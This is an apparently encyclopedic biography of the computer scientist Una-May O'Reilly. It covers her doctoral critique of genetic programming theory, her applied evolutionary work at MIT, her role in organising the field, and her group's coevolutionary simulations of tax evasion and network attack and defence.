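# Una-May O'Reilly: from genetic programming to adversarial AI at MIT

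## What did O'Reilly's doctoral work find out about genetic programming?

Una-May O'Reilly is an American-Canadian computer scientist who studies evolutionary algorithms, which search for solutions by repeatedly selecting the better candidates from a population and varying them. She has worked at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) since 1996 and leads the Anyscale Learning For All (ALFA) research group at its Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. She began as a critic of the methods she uses, asking in her doctoral thesis whether genetic programming, the evolution of computer programs, works for the reasons its supporters gave. She later applied evolutionary algorithms to tax evasion and then to computer attack and defence, and she now combines them with large language models, which can write and analyse prose and code.

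### Evolving programs

Researchers first tried to turn the theory of evolution into a method of optimisation in the 1950s (White, 2014, *An Overview of Schema Theory*). In one common version, the genetic algorithm, each candidate solution is a string of 0s and 1s. A fitness function scores each string. Selection favours high-scoring strings, mutation changes a few bits at random, and crossover cuts two parent strings at the same point and joins the front of one to the back of the other.

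Genetic programming (GP) applies the same cycle to programs. Nichael Cramer evolved small programs in 1985, but John Koza made the method popular, chiefly with a 1992 book. The designer first chooses the primitives, which are functions such as addition or if-then-else and terminals such as input variables and constants. A program is a tree, with functions at the branching points and terminals at the leaves. The algorithm creates a population of random trees, runs each one on test cases with known answers, and scores it by how close its output is to those answers. It then picks parents, favouring the fitter ones, and makes the next generation largely by crossover, which here means swapping a randomly chosen subtree of one parent for a subtree of the other. The cycle repeats until a program passes all the tests or time runs out.

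For example, suppose the target is x² + x + 1 and the tests are x = 0, 1 and 2, with correct answers 1, 3 and 7. One parent is (x × x) + x, which returns 0, 2 and 6, for a total error of 3. The other is 2 × (x + 1), which returns 2, 4 and 6, also for a total error of 3. Crossover happens to swap the last x in the first tree with the subtree (x + 1) in the second. One child is (x × x) + (x + 1), which is the target. The other is 2 × x, which has a total error of 5 and will probably be dropped by selection.

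In this case, crossover moved a useful part from one program into another that lacked it. The building block hypothesis holds that evolutionary search works this way in general, by combining small, fit fragments into larger ones. O'Reilly spent much of her doctorate testing whether genetic programming does this.

### The road to the thesis

O'Reilly had little interest in computing at school, when programmers still used punch cards, and first studied it at university. Woods (2025) writes in *Evolutionary Algorithms, Adversarial Intelligence, and Cybersecurity* that she liked giving a machine exact instructions that included choices and repetition, because it reminded her of a brain turning sensory input into behaviour. That led her to artificial intelligence, and she took up evolutionary algorithms because evolution had already produced many forms of intelligence. She told Woods that her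 doctorate was about using machine learning to generate code: "in fact, I was trying to evolve code."

O'Reilly's first degree is from the University of Calgary. She did her graduate work at Carleton University in Ottawa, where she wrote a series of papers with the computer scientist Franz Oppacher. She also held a graduate fellowship at the Santa Fe Institute in New Mexico, which issued several of those papers as working papers. "An Experimental Perspective on Genetic Programming", from 1992, the year of Koza's book, is the earliest of their GP papers listed in Langdon's *Genetic Programming Bibliography entries for Una-May O'Reilly*.

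O'Reilly's thesis, *An Analysis of Genetic Programming*, probably dates from 1995, although some biographical summaries give 1996. Its identifier in Carleton's repository includes the year 1995, and a later paper that O'Reilly co-wrote dates it to 22 September 1995. Biographical accounts also describe it as one of the first theses on genetic programming, which is plausible because it was finished three years after Koza's book.

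### Designer's luck and missing hierarchy

O'Reilly (1995) combined experiments with theory, and first examined how much of GP's success is due to the person who sets it up. Her experiments showed that performance depends on "propitious designer choices" of the primitives and of the test suite. The example above shows why. With addition, multiplication, x and the constant 1 available, the target is a tree of seven nodes. Without the constant, the search must first find a roundabout way of making a 1. The tests matter as much. If the designer had tested only x = 0 and x = 1, the wrong program 2x + 1 would have scored perfectly. A published success with GP is therefore partly due to whoever chose the primitives and tests, and a reader cannot easily separate the designer's contribution from GP's.

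She then tested whether GP builds programs hierarchically. If the building block hypothesis holds, a run should first discover small useful subprograms and then assemble them into bigger ones. In her experiments with the earliest standard version of GP, she found no sign that the search exploited this process. The result covered only one version of the algorithm on the problems she tried, so on its own it was limited evidence against the hypothesis. The theoretical part of the thesis questioned the reasons for expecting hierarchy.

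### The schema theorem

Those reasons came from John Holland's work on genetic algorithms in 1975. Holland's central notion was the schema, a pattern such as 1\*0\*\*, in which each asterisk means "either value". Every string that fits the pattern is an instance of it, so when an algorithm scores one string it learns a little about many schemata at once. Holland's schema theorem puts a lower limit on how many instances of a schema to expect in the next generation. In the form that White gives, with slightly simplified symbols, it is:

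E[m(H, t+1)] ≥ m(H, t) × [f(H, t) / F(t)] × [1 − p_c × d(H)/(L − 1)] × (1 − p_m)^o(H)

Here H is the schema, t is the generation, and E is the expected value. m(H, t) is the number of instances of H in the population, f(H, t) is the average fitness of those instances, and F(t) is the average fitness of the whole population. L is the length of the strings. The defining length d(H) is the distance between the schema's first and last fixed positions, and the order o(H) is the number of fixed positions. p_c and p_m are the probabilities of crossover and mutation.

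For example, suppose strings have length 11, the crossover probability is 0.7, there is no mutation, and a schema is 20% fitter than average. If the schema's fixed positions span a distance of 2, the theorem's lower limit on its number of copies in the next generation is 1.2 × (1 − 0.7 × 0.2), or about 1.03 times the present number, so the schema spreads. If they span a distance of 8, the limit falls to about 0.53 times the present number, because crossover can cut the pattern in more places. This is why a building block is defined as a short, low-order schema with above-average fitness.

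O'Reilly and Oppacher (1992), in *The Troubling Aspects of a Building Block Hypothesis for Genetic Programming*, extended this to program trees. (The bibliography dates the working paper to 1992, but its Santa Fe number, 94-02-001, suggests 1994; the published version came out in 1995.) They defined schema, order and defining length for trees, derived a GP schema theorem from these definitions, and used the theorem to state a building block hypothesis precisely enough to test. Their definition of a schema, like others of the period, did not include position, so the same schema could occur several times in one program.

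They then questioned their own construction. Building blocks can accumulate over many generations only if fragments are reliably fit and compact, and GP guarantees neither.

The first difficulty is fitness, because a fragment's value depends heavily on the program around it. In the example, (x + 1) belonged to a parent that missed by 3 and then to a child that was perfect. If crossover had put it in place of the first x instead, the result would have been ((x + 1) × x) + x, which misses by 2. When two bit strings cross over, they swap bits at the same positions, but GP crossover can put a subtree almost anywhere, so a fragment's context is likely to change from one generation to the next. The observed fitness of a schema therefore varies widely, and f(H, t) is a poor guide to how the schema will do later.

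The compactness term is also unstable. In Holland's formula the risk of a cut is d(H)/(L − 1), where the length L is constant, but program trees vary in size. If crossover cuts any link of a tree with equal probability, a fragment held together by two links has a one-in-five chance of being cut in a program with ten links and a one-in-twenty chance in a program with forty. Since the programs that contain a schema change size essentially at random, the compactness term in the GP theorem is a random variable, and O'Reilly and Oppacher considered low variance in it "fortuitous rather than assured".

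The argument shows that a schema theorem does not justify inferring that GP assembles building blocks, because the inference needs statistical regularities that GP does not guarantee. It does not prove that GP never assembles them, and GP might well do so on a problem where fragments keep their value from one context to another. In a note on the published version of O'Reilly and Oppacher, the bibliography's compiler, William Langdon, writes that the paper "comprehensively trashes" both the theorem and the hypothesis, and that some of its arguments apply equally well to bit-string genetic algorithms.

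White distinguishes two versions of the hypothesis. In the strong "static" version, the algorithm converges on whichever class of schemata has the best average fitness. White counts O'Reilly and Oppacher's 1995 paper among the work that makes this version unlikely. He considers the ordinary version, that good genetic algorithms combine building blocks into better solutions, vague enough to be true on some readings.

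### Search without a population

If genetic programming gets its power from combining fragments of many parent programs, a method that uses a single program and no crossover should do much worse. O'Reilly built such methods and tested them on the same kind of problem.

She first needed a way to make small changes to a program while always keeping it valid. Her operator, HVL-Mutate (for "hierarchical variable length"), picks a random node in a copy of the program's tree and then, with equal probability, inserts, substitutes or deletes. Insertion puts a random function above the node and fills that function's other arguments at random. Substitution exchanges the node's function for another with the same number of arguments. Deletion replaces the node with its largest child subtree, which can remove a lot of code at once.

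Two old search methods, hill climbing and simulated annealing, could then work on programs. A hill climber mutates its current program and keeps the result if it is good enough. Stochastic iterated hill climbing also restarts from a new random program when it gets stuck. Simulated annealing also works on a single program but sometimes accepts a worse one, less often as the run goes on.

In *Program Search with a Hierarchical Variable Length Representation*, O'Reilly and Oppacher (1994) compared hill climbing and simulated annealing with GP under three different crossover operators, on problems previously tackled only with GP. They measured the likelihood of success, the number of evaluations needed and the characteristics of the resulting programs. They described these as the first reported experiments in program discovery with either alternative to GP. They thought it far from obvious beforehand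 that mutation alone could cope, but hill climbing or simulated annealing also worked on every GP problem they had tried up to then. According to the Santa Fe Institute's summary of the paper, the results favour no one technique.

They concluded that some of the success credited to evolution was due to the representation, because all three methods searched the same space of trees that can grow and shrink. The choice of search strategy should depend on the problem's landscape, meaning how fitness changes from one program to its neighbours, and on practical matters such as simplicity and the amount of computation required.

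In *Hybridized Crossover-Based Search Techniques for Program Discovery* (1995), Oppacher and O'Reilly added crossover to hill climbing and simulated annealing, and solved some problems with fewer evaluations and a greater probability of success than GP. They also improved GP by pausing it at fixed intervals to hill-climb from a few of its programs. The climbing step could use either mutation or crossover. For crossover, the mate could come from the whole population or from a pool of the fittest programs, or it could be a new random tree. The random tree is relevant to the argument about building blocks because it has inherited nothing, so crossover with it amounts to a large mutation.

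In the thesis, several of these hybrids succeeded more often than plain GP and processed fewer candidate programs. In *A Comparative Analysis of Genetic Programming*, O'Reilly and Oppacher (1996) presented the comparisons and hybrids together and suggested that practitioners view all of these algorithms from the perspective of evolution. O'Reilly claimed only that the rivals were comparable to GP, and sometimes better, "on a small suite" of problems. Such a result can refute the idea that program discovery needs a population and crossover, but it cannot rank the methods in general, and she did not try to. She recommended adding local search to GP's global search rather than abandoning GP.

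Genetic algorithms on bit strings had similar trouble. In *The Building Block Fallacy*, Thornton (1999) cited other researchers' experiments in which a simple form of hill climbing outperformed genetic algorithms.

### Replies and sequels

The most direct theoretical reply changed the algorithm. *A New Schema Theory for Genetic Programming with One-point Crossover* (Poli and Langdon, 1997) proposed a simpler definition of a schema, closer to Holland's, together with point mutation and a new kind of crossover that cuts both parents at matching positions. This led to an improved theorem that converges towards Holland's original, though much of the improvement comes from restricting crossover, whose lack of constraint O'Reilly and Oppacher had complained about. Riccardo Poli's later work went further. *Exact Schema Theory for Genetic Programming and Variable-Length Genetic Algorithms* (Poli,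 2001) is part of a body of work that replaced the theorem's inequality with an equality, by counting the schemata that crossover creates as well as those it destroys. White credits Poli with answering every attack on the schema theorem that he could find.

An exact theorem still does not establish the building block hypothesis. White points out that Holland's theorem predicts the spread of good schemata but does not explain how they combine into a final solution. Poli and Langdon did not champion the hypothesis either. Their 1998 report *Why "Building Blocks" Don't Work on Parity Problems* described a landscape like a needle in a haystack. That year O'Reilly wrote a paper with them on how much schema fitness varies and how likely a new schema is to die out quickly, the two quantities central to her criticism.

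In *Using Building Block Functions to Investigate a Building Block Hypothesis* (1994), O'Reilly and Oppacher proposed test functions that deliberately included fit schemata, so that an experimenter could observe whether partial solutions multiply and whether crossover combines them. In 1998 she took up this approach with David Goldberg, a leading theorist of genetic algorithms, in two papers on how the structure of a fitness function affects which partial solutions GP acquires and where in the program they end up. Goldberg and O'Reilly defended deliberately artificial problems as "the only practical means of systematically extending GP understanding and design", a passage reproduced in *Computational Complexity Analysis of Genetic Programming* (2018). With Goldberg and Kumara Sastry, she later wrote about the supply of building blocks in GP (2003) and the population size GP needs (2004).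 She evidently still found the concept of building blocks useful once the blocks were specified.

Two of the problems from the work with Goldberg, ORDER and MAJORITY, later made proofs possible. Both use a single joining function and a set of leaves x₁ to xₙ, each with a complement, x̄₁ to x̄ₙ. A program is scored by reading its leaves from left to right, without running it. In ORDER, it earns a point for each xᵢ that appears before its complement. This models conditional code, where what comes first decides what gets executed. In MAJORITY, it earns a point for each xᵢ that appears at least once and at least as often as its complement. The best score on either is n.

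In *Computational Complexity Analysis of Simple Genetic Programming On Two Problems* (2010; published in the *Foundations of Genetic Algorithms* proceedings in 2011), Durrett, Neumann and O'Reilly asked how many evaluations a very simple GP needs to reach that score. Their algorithm, which descends from the thesis's hill climber, keeps one program and applies a trimmed version of HVL-Mutate whose deletions remove only a leaf and its parent. It accepts either any child at least as good as the parent or only children that are strictly better. For one mutation per step, they proved the bounds below, where O(...) means "grows no faster than, up to a constant factor" and T is the largest size the tree reaches.

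| Acceptance rule | ORDER | MAJORITY |
|---|---|---|
| Equal or better | O(nT), worst case | O(nT log n), average case |
| Strictly better only | O(n²), worst case, if the first tree has O(n) leaves | Infinite expected time, average case |

To see the cause of the last entry, suppose the starting tree contains three copies of x̄₁ and no x₁. One mutation can narrow that gap by at most two, so the first useful step leaves the score unchanged, and an algorithm that accepts only improvements rejects it. Once every other variable is right, the algorithm is permanently stuck. The probability that a random starting tree leads to this failure does not approach zero as n grows, and in simulations the failure rate was much higher than the proven lower bound. Even with several mutations per step, the worst-case expected time under this strict rule is at least exponential in n.

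On ORDER, the same tolerance for changes that leave the score unchanged does harm. Only the first occurrence of a variable counts there, so the algorithm keeps accepting useless insertions, the tree grows, and improvements become harder to find. Whether the search ever finishes depends here on whether such changes are accepted, a choice a practitioner might make by habit.

The proofs support one of the thesis's experimental conclusions by showing that, on some problems, mutating a single program is guaranteed to succeed without a population or crossover. Durrett and colleagues advised practitioners to check that they need these features before building them in, but did not conclude that GP can do without either. They also acknowledged that neither problem's score depends on the hierarchy of the tree, which real applications of GP cannot ignore, so the proofs do not help answer the thesis's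 question about hierarchical search. O'Reilly, Frank Neumann and others extended this work in 2012 with a paper on the importance of mutation in another model problem. As late as 2018, *Computational Complexity Analysis of Genetic Programming* described standard GP systems as far harder to analyse than standard genetic algorithms.

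## How did her career develop at MIT and in the evolutionary computation community?

O'Reilly came to MIT as a postdoctoral fellow in 1996, soon after finishing her thesis. By 2011, when her proofs with Durrett and Neumann came out, she had applied evolutionary algorithms to buildings, compilers, circuits, share portfolios and flavours, and had become one of the main organisers of her field.

She has made her career at MIT as a research scientist rather than a professor. In 2003 she belonged to the Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, which merged that year with the Laboratory for Computer Science to form CSAIL. MIT CSAIL's *O'Reilly Honored with Top Prize at EvoStar Conference*, a notice about a 2013 award, calls her a principal research scientist, as does EmTech MENA's conference biography, *Una-May O'Reilly*. Other biographies call her a senior research scientist. CSAIL has both positions,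 so she may have moved from one to the other.

### From buildings to flavours

O'Reilly's earliest application paper in Langdon's bibliography, written with Girish Ramachandran and dated 1998, is about using evolution to design architectural form. From 2001 she worked with Martin Hemberg and others on Genr8, a tool for designing digital surfaces. Genr8 grows a surface by repeatedly applying a set of rules, which it finds by grammatical evolution. In this relative of GP, each candidate is a list of numbers that select options from a grammar defining what is valid. The architect Achim Menges co-wrote several of the Genr8 papers, including a 2008 chapter on architects' experience with the tool.

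Her engineering work included GRACE (2006), a system for exploring designs of analog circuits, which handle continuously varying signals rather than 0s and 1s. In 2008 and 2009 she published papers with Ying Becker and others on evolving formulas for choosing stocks. One dealt with overfitting, in which a formula matches past data so closely that it does badly on new data.

Her flavour research with the Swiss company Givaudan had little data to work with, because human tasters can rate only so many mixtures. The title of a 2010 paper, "Learning a Lot from Only a Little", refers to this problem. O'Reilly, Kalyan Veeramachaneni, Katya Vladislavleva and colleagues used GP to identify which ingredients mattered to a panel and which tasters had similar preferences, and evolutionary methods to search for better flavours. The models learned from tasters' ratings, so they could reduce tasting but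 not end it, although press coverage presented the project as a replacement for taste testers.

By 2013 her group was also working on wind energy, clinical medicine and online courses. In its citation for her honorary degree, Dalhousie University (2024) mentioned her work on the layout of turbines in a wind farm and the heartbeats of thousands of cardiac patients. She also holds a patent on a genetic algorithm that suggests internet names.

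### Evolving part of a compiler

The compiler project shows most clearly what GP could do in practice. A compiler translates a program into machine instructions and tries to make the result run fast. Some decisions are too hard to make optimally in a reasonable time, so compilers rely on heuristics, or rules of thumb. In *Meta Optimization* (2003), Stephenson, Amarasinghe and colleagues, including O'Reilly, observed that many of these heuristics depend on a "priority function", a formula that ranks the compiler's options. They used GP to evolve that formula and left the rest of the compiler unchanged. This kept the search small, and the compiler's existing algorithm still handled the correctness of the translation.

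Their main example was hyperblock formation. When a program reaches an if-then-else, a fast processor guesses which way it will go and starts work early, and a wrong guess wastes that work. The alternative is to execute both paths and discard the results of the wrong one. This pays off when the branch is hard to predict and the paths are short, but otherwise it clogs the processor with useless instructions. The compiler therefore has to choose which paths to merge into a single block, called a hyperblock. Trimaran, the compiler they modified, ranked each path by a hand-written formula:

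priority = e × h × (2.1 − d − o)

Here e is how often the program takes the path. The factor h is normally 1, but 0.25 if the path contains a hazard, such as a procedure call, that hinders other optimisations. The term d is the length of the path's longest chain of dependent instructions, and o is the number of instructions in the path, each as a fraction of the largest value among the competing paths. If a program takes a path 60% of the time, with d = 0.5 and o = 0.6, the path's priority is 0.6 × 1 × 1.0 = 0.6, or 0.15 if it contains a hazard. Compiler writers usually set constants like 2.1 and 0.25 by trial and error.

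The GP system built its formulas from arithmetic, comparisons, conditionals, constants and measured features of the code, such as the number of branches in a path and how predictable they were. The first population held 399 random formulas plus Trimaran's own. The system scored each formula by compiling benchmark programs with it and measuring how much faster they ran than with Trimaran's. When two formulas were equally fit, the system chose the smaller one, which kept most of the results readable. A run lasted 50 generations and took about a day for each training program on 15 to 20 machines in parallel.

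Stephenson and colleagues tried two kinds of training. One tailored a formula to a single program, and the other looked for a formula that worked well across a whole set. They then tested the formulas on new input data, and tested the general ones on programs that had played no part in training. They also repeated the exercise for register allocation, which decides which values stay in the processor's fastest storage, and for data prefetching, which fetches data from memory before the program needs it. The average gains in speed were:

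| Optimisation | Tailored formula, training data | Tailored formula, new data | General formula, training data | General formula, new data | General formula, unseen programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperblock formation | 54% | 23% | 44% | 25% | 9% |
| Register allocation | 8% | 6% | 3% | 3% | 2–3% |
| Data prefetching | 35% | 40% | 31% | 36% | 1% |

The last column matters most for an ordinary compiler, which has to handle programs its designers have never seen. The 9% gain for hyperblocks is a good result for changing one formula, although three of the twelve unseen programs ran slightly slower. Register allocation improved little, but experts had already studied it intensively.

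The prefetching results show how the choice of training programs can limit how well evolved formulas generalize. The formulas did well mainly by prefetching rarely, and switching prefetching off came within 7% of the tailored formulas' performance. But a couple of programs in a newer benchmark suite needed aggressive prefetching, and the average gain on that suite almost vanished. Stephenson and colleagues warned that developers who trained only on the benchmarks used to judge their compiler might make it less general. The prefetching tests ran on a real Intel Itanium processor, while the other two experiments used a simulation of a similar one.

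The best hyperblock formula penalised hazards, as the human one did. It also slightly penalised frequently used paths, which seems backwards, and the team could not fully explain why it worked.

The thesis's doubts about GP apply here too. Stephenson and colleagues gave the traditional explanation of crossover, that it spreads "favorable building blocks" through the population, but they did not compare GP with hill climbing or any other search. When GP tailored the hyperblock formula to one program, the initial random formulas often included one that already beat Trimaran's, and many runs improved only marginally after an early jump. The experiments therefore show that automatic search can beat a hand-tuned formula, but not how much of the gain required evolution. They also depended on the designer, as the thesis would predict, because people still chose the features and the GP settings.

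The wider project soon added a second method, a classifier trained on labelled examples. Stephenson's later doctoral thesis reported machine-learned heuristics that outperformed hand-made ones by up to three times. O'Reilly kept working with Saman Amarasinghe on making programs faster, including on OpenTuner (2014), a framework that automatically searches for a program's best settings.

### A new name and larger machines

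O'Reilly's group was originally called Evolutionary Design and Optimization. In *Una-May O'Reilly*, the biography on the group's website, she says that she founded the group and that it was renamed Anyscale Learning For All in 2013. She does not say when she founded it or why the new name refers to learning instead of evolution and design, though the change suits the group's work at the time.

GP takes a lot of computation because it runs every candidate program, but the work is easy to divide among machines, since one candidate's score usually does not depend on another's. From about 2011 the group built several systems to exploit this. FlexGP ran GP on rented cloud computers and combined many evolved models into an ensemble that made joint predictions. EC-Star, which O'Reilly described in 2012 with Mark Wagy and Babak Hodjat, used a "hub and spoke" design, connecting a very large number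 of machines to a central hub. The group also wrote a system for graphics processors.

In the same years O'Reilly worked on how researchers test GP. *Genetic Programming Needs Better Benchmarks* (2012), which she wrote with James McDermott and nine others, won GECCO's ten-year impact award in 2022. Her paper with Krzysztof Krawiec on "behavioral programming" is listed among GECCO's *Best paper award winners* for 2014, in the genetic programming track. Behavioral programming guides evolution by what a program does while running, as well as by its final answers.

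Security later became the group's main application. O'Reilly says most of the group's funding now comes from the US government, including the defence research agency DARPA.

### Organising the field

Early in her career, O'Reilly chaired the first workshop for graduate students at the 1997 Genetic Programming conference, and in 1999 she co-edited the third volume of *Advances in Genetic Programming*. Some online lists of her works wrongly include the first volume, from 1994, and *A Field Guide to Genetic Programming*, which Riccardo Poli, William Langdon and Nicholas McPhee wrote.

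The International Society for Genetic and Evolutionary Computation (ISGEC) formed in 2000, when a society for genetic algorithms merged with the organisers of the GP conferences, according to its *Society Inducts New Fellows and Senior Fellows* (2004). ISGEC then became SIGEVO, a special interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), one of the main professional societies in computing.

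One reason for the move was status. IlliGAL's *ISGEC to SIGEVO* (2005), a blog post by someone closely involved, complained that researchers in the field had too often ended up in "second tier schools, non-tenured posts, or non-CS departments". It argued that with the ACM's name on the conference proceedings, young academics would no longer have to defend publishing there. Heads of department had told the blogger that the change would not affect their decisions, but the blogger doubted this and compared them to shoppers who deny that brands influence them yet buy branded goods.

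CSAIL's notice calls O'Reilly a co-founder of SIGEVO and gives the year as 2004, while SIGEVO dates itself to 2005. Both years have some basis. Its first chair, Goodman, writes in *Professional Activities* that he won election in November 2004 and that the group began operating in January 2005. O'Reilly describes herself as an inaugural member of the executive board, which is more precise than "co-founder" because SIGEVO was an existing society in a new form.

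She was vice-chair of SIGEVO for two terms, from 2011 to 2015 and from 2015 to 2019, according to its lists of officers. She also mentions serving as secretary, which must have been before 2011, because other people hold that post in every list since then.

In 2005 O'Reilly was general chair of GECCO, the field's largest conference, which had drawn 530 participants the year before. She writes that she was the first woman in that role and "relatively junior" at the time. She also writes that she was the first female co-chair of EuroGP, the European conference on genetic programming. She co-edited its 2004 proceedings.

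She was on the first editorial board of *Genetic Programming and Evolvable Machines* and became its area editor for data analytics and knowledge discovery. She is also an area editor of the newer *ACM Transactions on Evolutionary Learning and Optimization*. According to Volume 17, Issue 3 of the SIGEVO newsletter, *SIGEVOlution*, she was one of six judges in 2024 for the Humies, cash prizes for evolutionary computation that produces results competitive with human work.

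Langdon lists O'Reilly as teaching an introductory GP tutorial at GECCO almost every year from 2011 to 2023, with her ALFA colleague Erik Hemberg from 2019. At MIT she has supervised undergraduates, master's and doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers, and has led the machine learning track of her department's doctoral admissions. She has also worked on how CSAIL reviews its principal and senior research scientists, and is preparing recommendations to clarify their responsibilities and career paths.

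### Honours and the women's meeting

ISGEC elected O'Reilly a Fellow in June 2004, the second year of the honour. The society's council and board nominated candidates, and all members could vote. ISGEC cited her long contribution to the theory of genetic programming, her leadership in "creative evolutionary design" and her upcoming role as chair of GECCO. Her thesis, nine years earlier, had challenged one of the field's favourite explanations.

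In 2013 she received the EvoStar award for Outstanding Contribution to Evolutionary Computation in Europe. EvoStar is a group of European conferences that includes EuroGP. She shared the award with Elena Marchiori, according to the list of past winners in EvoStar's *Evo\* Award for Outstanding Contribution to Evolutionary Computation in Europe 2023*, though CSAIL's notice mentions only O'Reilly.

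O'Reilly writes that a career award that year, evidently this one, prompted her to start an annual meeting for women in evolutionary computation. CSAIL also credits her with starting it, while Dalhousie calls her a co-founder. At the first meeting, held at GECCO in 2013, established women researchers welcomed and supported others. Students and junior researchers from other under-represented groups also began to come, and in 2019 GECCO changed the meeting's focus from "by women for women" to "GECCO women welcome EC newcomers". O'Reilly says she is especially proud that it now includes any under-represented member of the field.

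The meeting has continued under other organisers. Eva Tuba and Gloria Pietropolli ran the 2026 edition, by then called Women+@GECCO, and planned it around small groups discussing topics the participants chose. GECCO now describes it as a forum on equity, inclusion and research culture.

Dalhousie University, in Halifax, Nova Scotia, gave O'Reilly an honorary doctorate in May 2024, and she addressed the graduating computer scientists. The university cited her research, her chairing of GECCO and her efforts to open the field to women, including an appearance on *SciGirls*, an American television programme that encourages girls to take up science. The degree is a Doctor of Laws, but the title does not reflect her field. Everyone listed in Dalhousie's *2020 ‑ Present Honorary Degree Recipients* received the same title, including a biochemist and an architect.

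## Why and how did her group turn to adversarial AI and cybersecurity?

O'Reilly traces the turn to a project on tax abuse. She told Woods that it examined an "evolutionary arms race" between people who abuse the tax code and those who try to stop them. Seeing two adversaries adapt to each other made her think about replicating adversarial behaviour in other fields. She worked on the project with researchers at the MITRE Corporation, a non-profit that works for US government agencies. MITRE's innovation programme sponsored an early paper from the project, *Modeling tax evasion with genetic algorithms* (Warner, Wijesinghe and colleagues, 2015).

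### Tax evaders against auditors

After US tax authorities disallowed a shelter called BOSS, promoters came up with a variant, "Son of BOSS", that the new audit rules did not catch. In *Detecting tax evasion*, Hemberg, Rosen and colleagues (2016) treated this as a typical arms race, in which each side's improvement pushes the other to improve. They built a system called STEALTH to simulate the race.

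STEALTH coevolves a population of tax schemes with a population of audit policies. An ordinary evolutionary algorithm scores every candidate with the same fixed function, but coevolution uses two or more populations, and a candidate's fitness depends on the opponents or partners it meets.

A scheme is a sequence of transactions between taxpayers and partnerships. The algorithm stores it as a list of integers and decodes the list with a grammar, as Genr8 did for surfaces. To choose one of five available parties to a transaction, for example, it divides the next integer by five and uses the remainder. The integer 11 leaves a remainder of 1, which selects a partnership called NewCo. A simulator then checks that each transaction is allowed, carries it out and calculates the tax.

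An audit policy is a list of weights, one for each type of suspicious event. The weights must add up to 1, because auditors have limited resources. To get a scheme's audit score, s, the simulator multiplies each weight by the number of times that event occurs and adds up the results. If the scheme generates a deductible loss of d, the two sides score:

scheme's fitness = d × (1 − s)

audit policy's fitness = −d × (1 − s)

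For example, suppose a scheme generates a loss of 100 and contains one suspicious event. If the audit policy gives this event a weight of 0.2, the scheme scores 80 and the policy −80. If the weight is 0.9, they score 10 and −10. Selection therefore favours auditors who concentrate on the event, but that leaves them only 0.1 for everything else, so a different scheme can do well. Hemberg and colleagues interpret s as the likelihood of an audit, but it is a measure of suspicion rather than a probability, since a scheme that repeats an event can push it above 1.

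They tested STEALTH on a known scheme called iBOB. In their example, a Mr Jones controls a chain of partnerships that owns a hotel. His share of the hotel is worth $198, but its "basis", roughly what it cost, is $119, so a sale would give him a taxable gain of $79. Before the sale, a family trust that he also controls buys the stake in the hotel's partnership with a $198 promissory note that it never intends to pay. The trust then uses an option in the tax code to raise the basis to $198, which eliminates the taxable gain.

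The team ran three experiments, each with 100 runs of 100 generations. Each population had 100 members, and each member faced half of the opposing population. In the first experiment, the auditors could not detect iBOB. The search found the scheme in 34% of runs, and it then took over the population. In the other runs, the auditors suppressed an early scheme and the evaders got stuck, or the two sides oscillated. In the second experiment, the auditors could detect iBOB, and the evaders never gained an advantage.

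The third experiment forced every audit policy to ignore one type of event, so evaders always had a gap to exploit. The two sides kept adapting to each other indefinitely. New schemes spread quickly and auditors caught up slowly, which Hemberg and colleagues thought was true of real audits. But they had designed the experiment to oscillate, so the result is evidence that the model can represent an arms race, not that real evaders and auditors behave this way.

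They did little to check the results against real schemes. The search rediscovered iBOB, which they already knew about. They then added more layers of partnerships and devised two new sequences of transactions themselves, one that avoids tax and a similar one that brings no benefit. The search found the first and, in 100 runs, never the second, so it could distinguish a scheme that works from a similar one that doesn't.

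STEALTH needed no taxpayer data, so it avoided privacy problems and was not limited to known kinds of abuse. Hemberg and colleagues left comparison with tax returns and review by tax experts for later. They acknowledged that their model of tax law was very simple and that the search needed a restricted grammar to succeed. They presented the restriction as a convenient way to add expert knowledge. O'Reilly had called this kind of help "propitious designer choices" in her thesis.

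### Artificial adversarial intelligence

O'Reilly calls the wider subject "artificial adversarial intelligence". On her group's website, she defines adversarial intelligence as "the thinking underlying adversarial behavior", which draws on planning, learning, technical skill and expert knowledge. The artificial kind is a computational replica of that thinking. Adversarial learning is adaptation under pressure from a competitor. She considers it an under-explored part of intelligence, given how common and important it is. Her examples include predators and prey, viruses and their hosts, cybersecurity, and squirrels and the owners of bird feeders.

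The examples show that adversarial learning is common, but not that researchers have neglected it, since game-playing programs have long learned by competing. Her claim of neglect is easier to defend for security. *Adversarial Genetic Programming for Cyber Security* (O'Reilly, Toutouh and colleagues, 2020) lists ten representative projects in that field. Eight use coevolution, but only two of those combine it with genetic programming, and both came from her group.

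In *An Artificial Coevolutionary Framework for Adversarial AI*, O'Reilly and Hemberg (2018) also make the practical argument that a defender who is forced to react is already too late. They propose simulating many possible attacks and counter-moves in advance and choosing a defence that holds up against them.

### RIVALS

The group announced its first system for doing this, RIVALS, in *Investigating Coevolutionary Archive Based Genetic Algorithms on Cyber Defense Networks* (Garcia, Lugo and colleagues, 2017). The simplest of its algorithms came from the tax study. RIVALS first addressed denial-of-service attacks, which overload a network so that it cannot serve its users. DARPA supported the work. In slides from 2018–2019, the ALFA Group names the DARPA programme as XD3, which dealt with extreme denial-of-service attacks. The group also thanks MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a federally funded defence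 laboratory, and companies that support cybersecurity research at CSAIL. O'Reilly may have got the idea from the tax project, but sponsors helped decide where she applied it.

RIVALS has a population of attackers and a population of defenders. A simulator pairs them in "engagements", in which a defender tries to complete a mission on a network under attack. Attackers gain fitness by disrupting the mission and defenders by completing it, and both gain more if they use fewer resources. Grammars define what each side can do. O'Reilly and colleagues describe three uses: keeping a network running during denial-of-service attacks, containing malware by dividing a network into segments, and using decoys to mislead an intruder who is mapping a network. In the segmentation study, *Adversarial co-evolution of attack and defense in a segmented computer network* (2018), the researchers found effective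 defences for four network layouts, as well as strong attacks that nobody had specified beforehand.

The denial-of-service work has the most detailed published numbers. In *Grammatical Evolution with Coevolutionary Algorithms in Cyber Security* (2018), Hemberg, Erb Lugo and colleagues simulated networks of 7, 25 and 36 nodes running Chord, a protocol that links computers in a ring with no central server to attack. In one problem, the defender chooses which nodes host the resources for six tasks, and the attacker chooses which nodes to disable. The defender's score is the fraction of tasks that succeed, minus penalties for trivial or duplicate tasks. The attacker's score is the fraction that fail, minus a small penalty for each attack.

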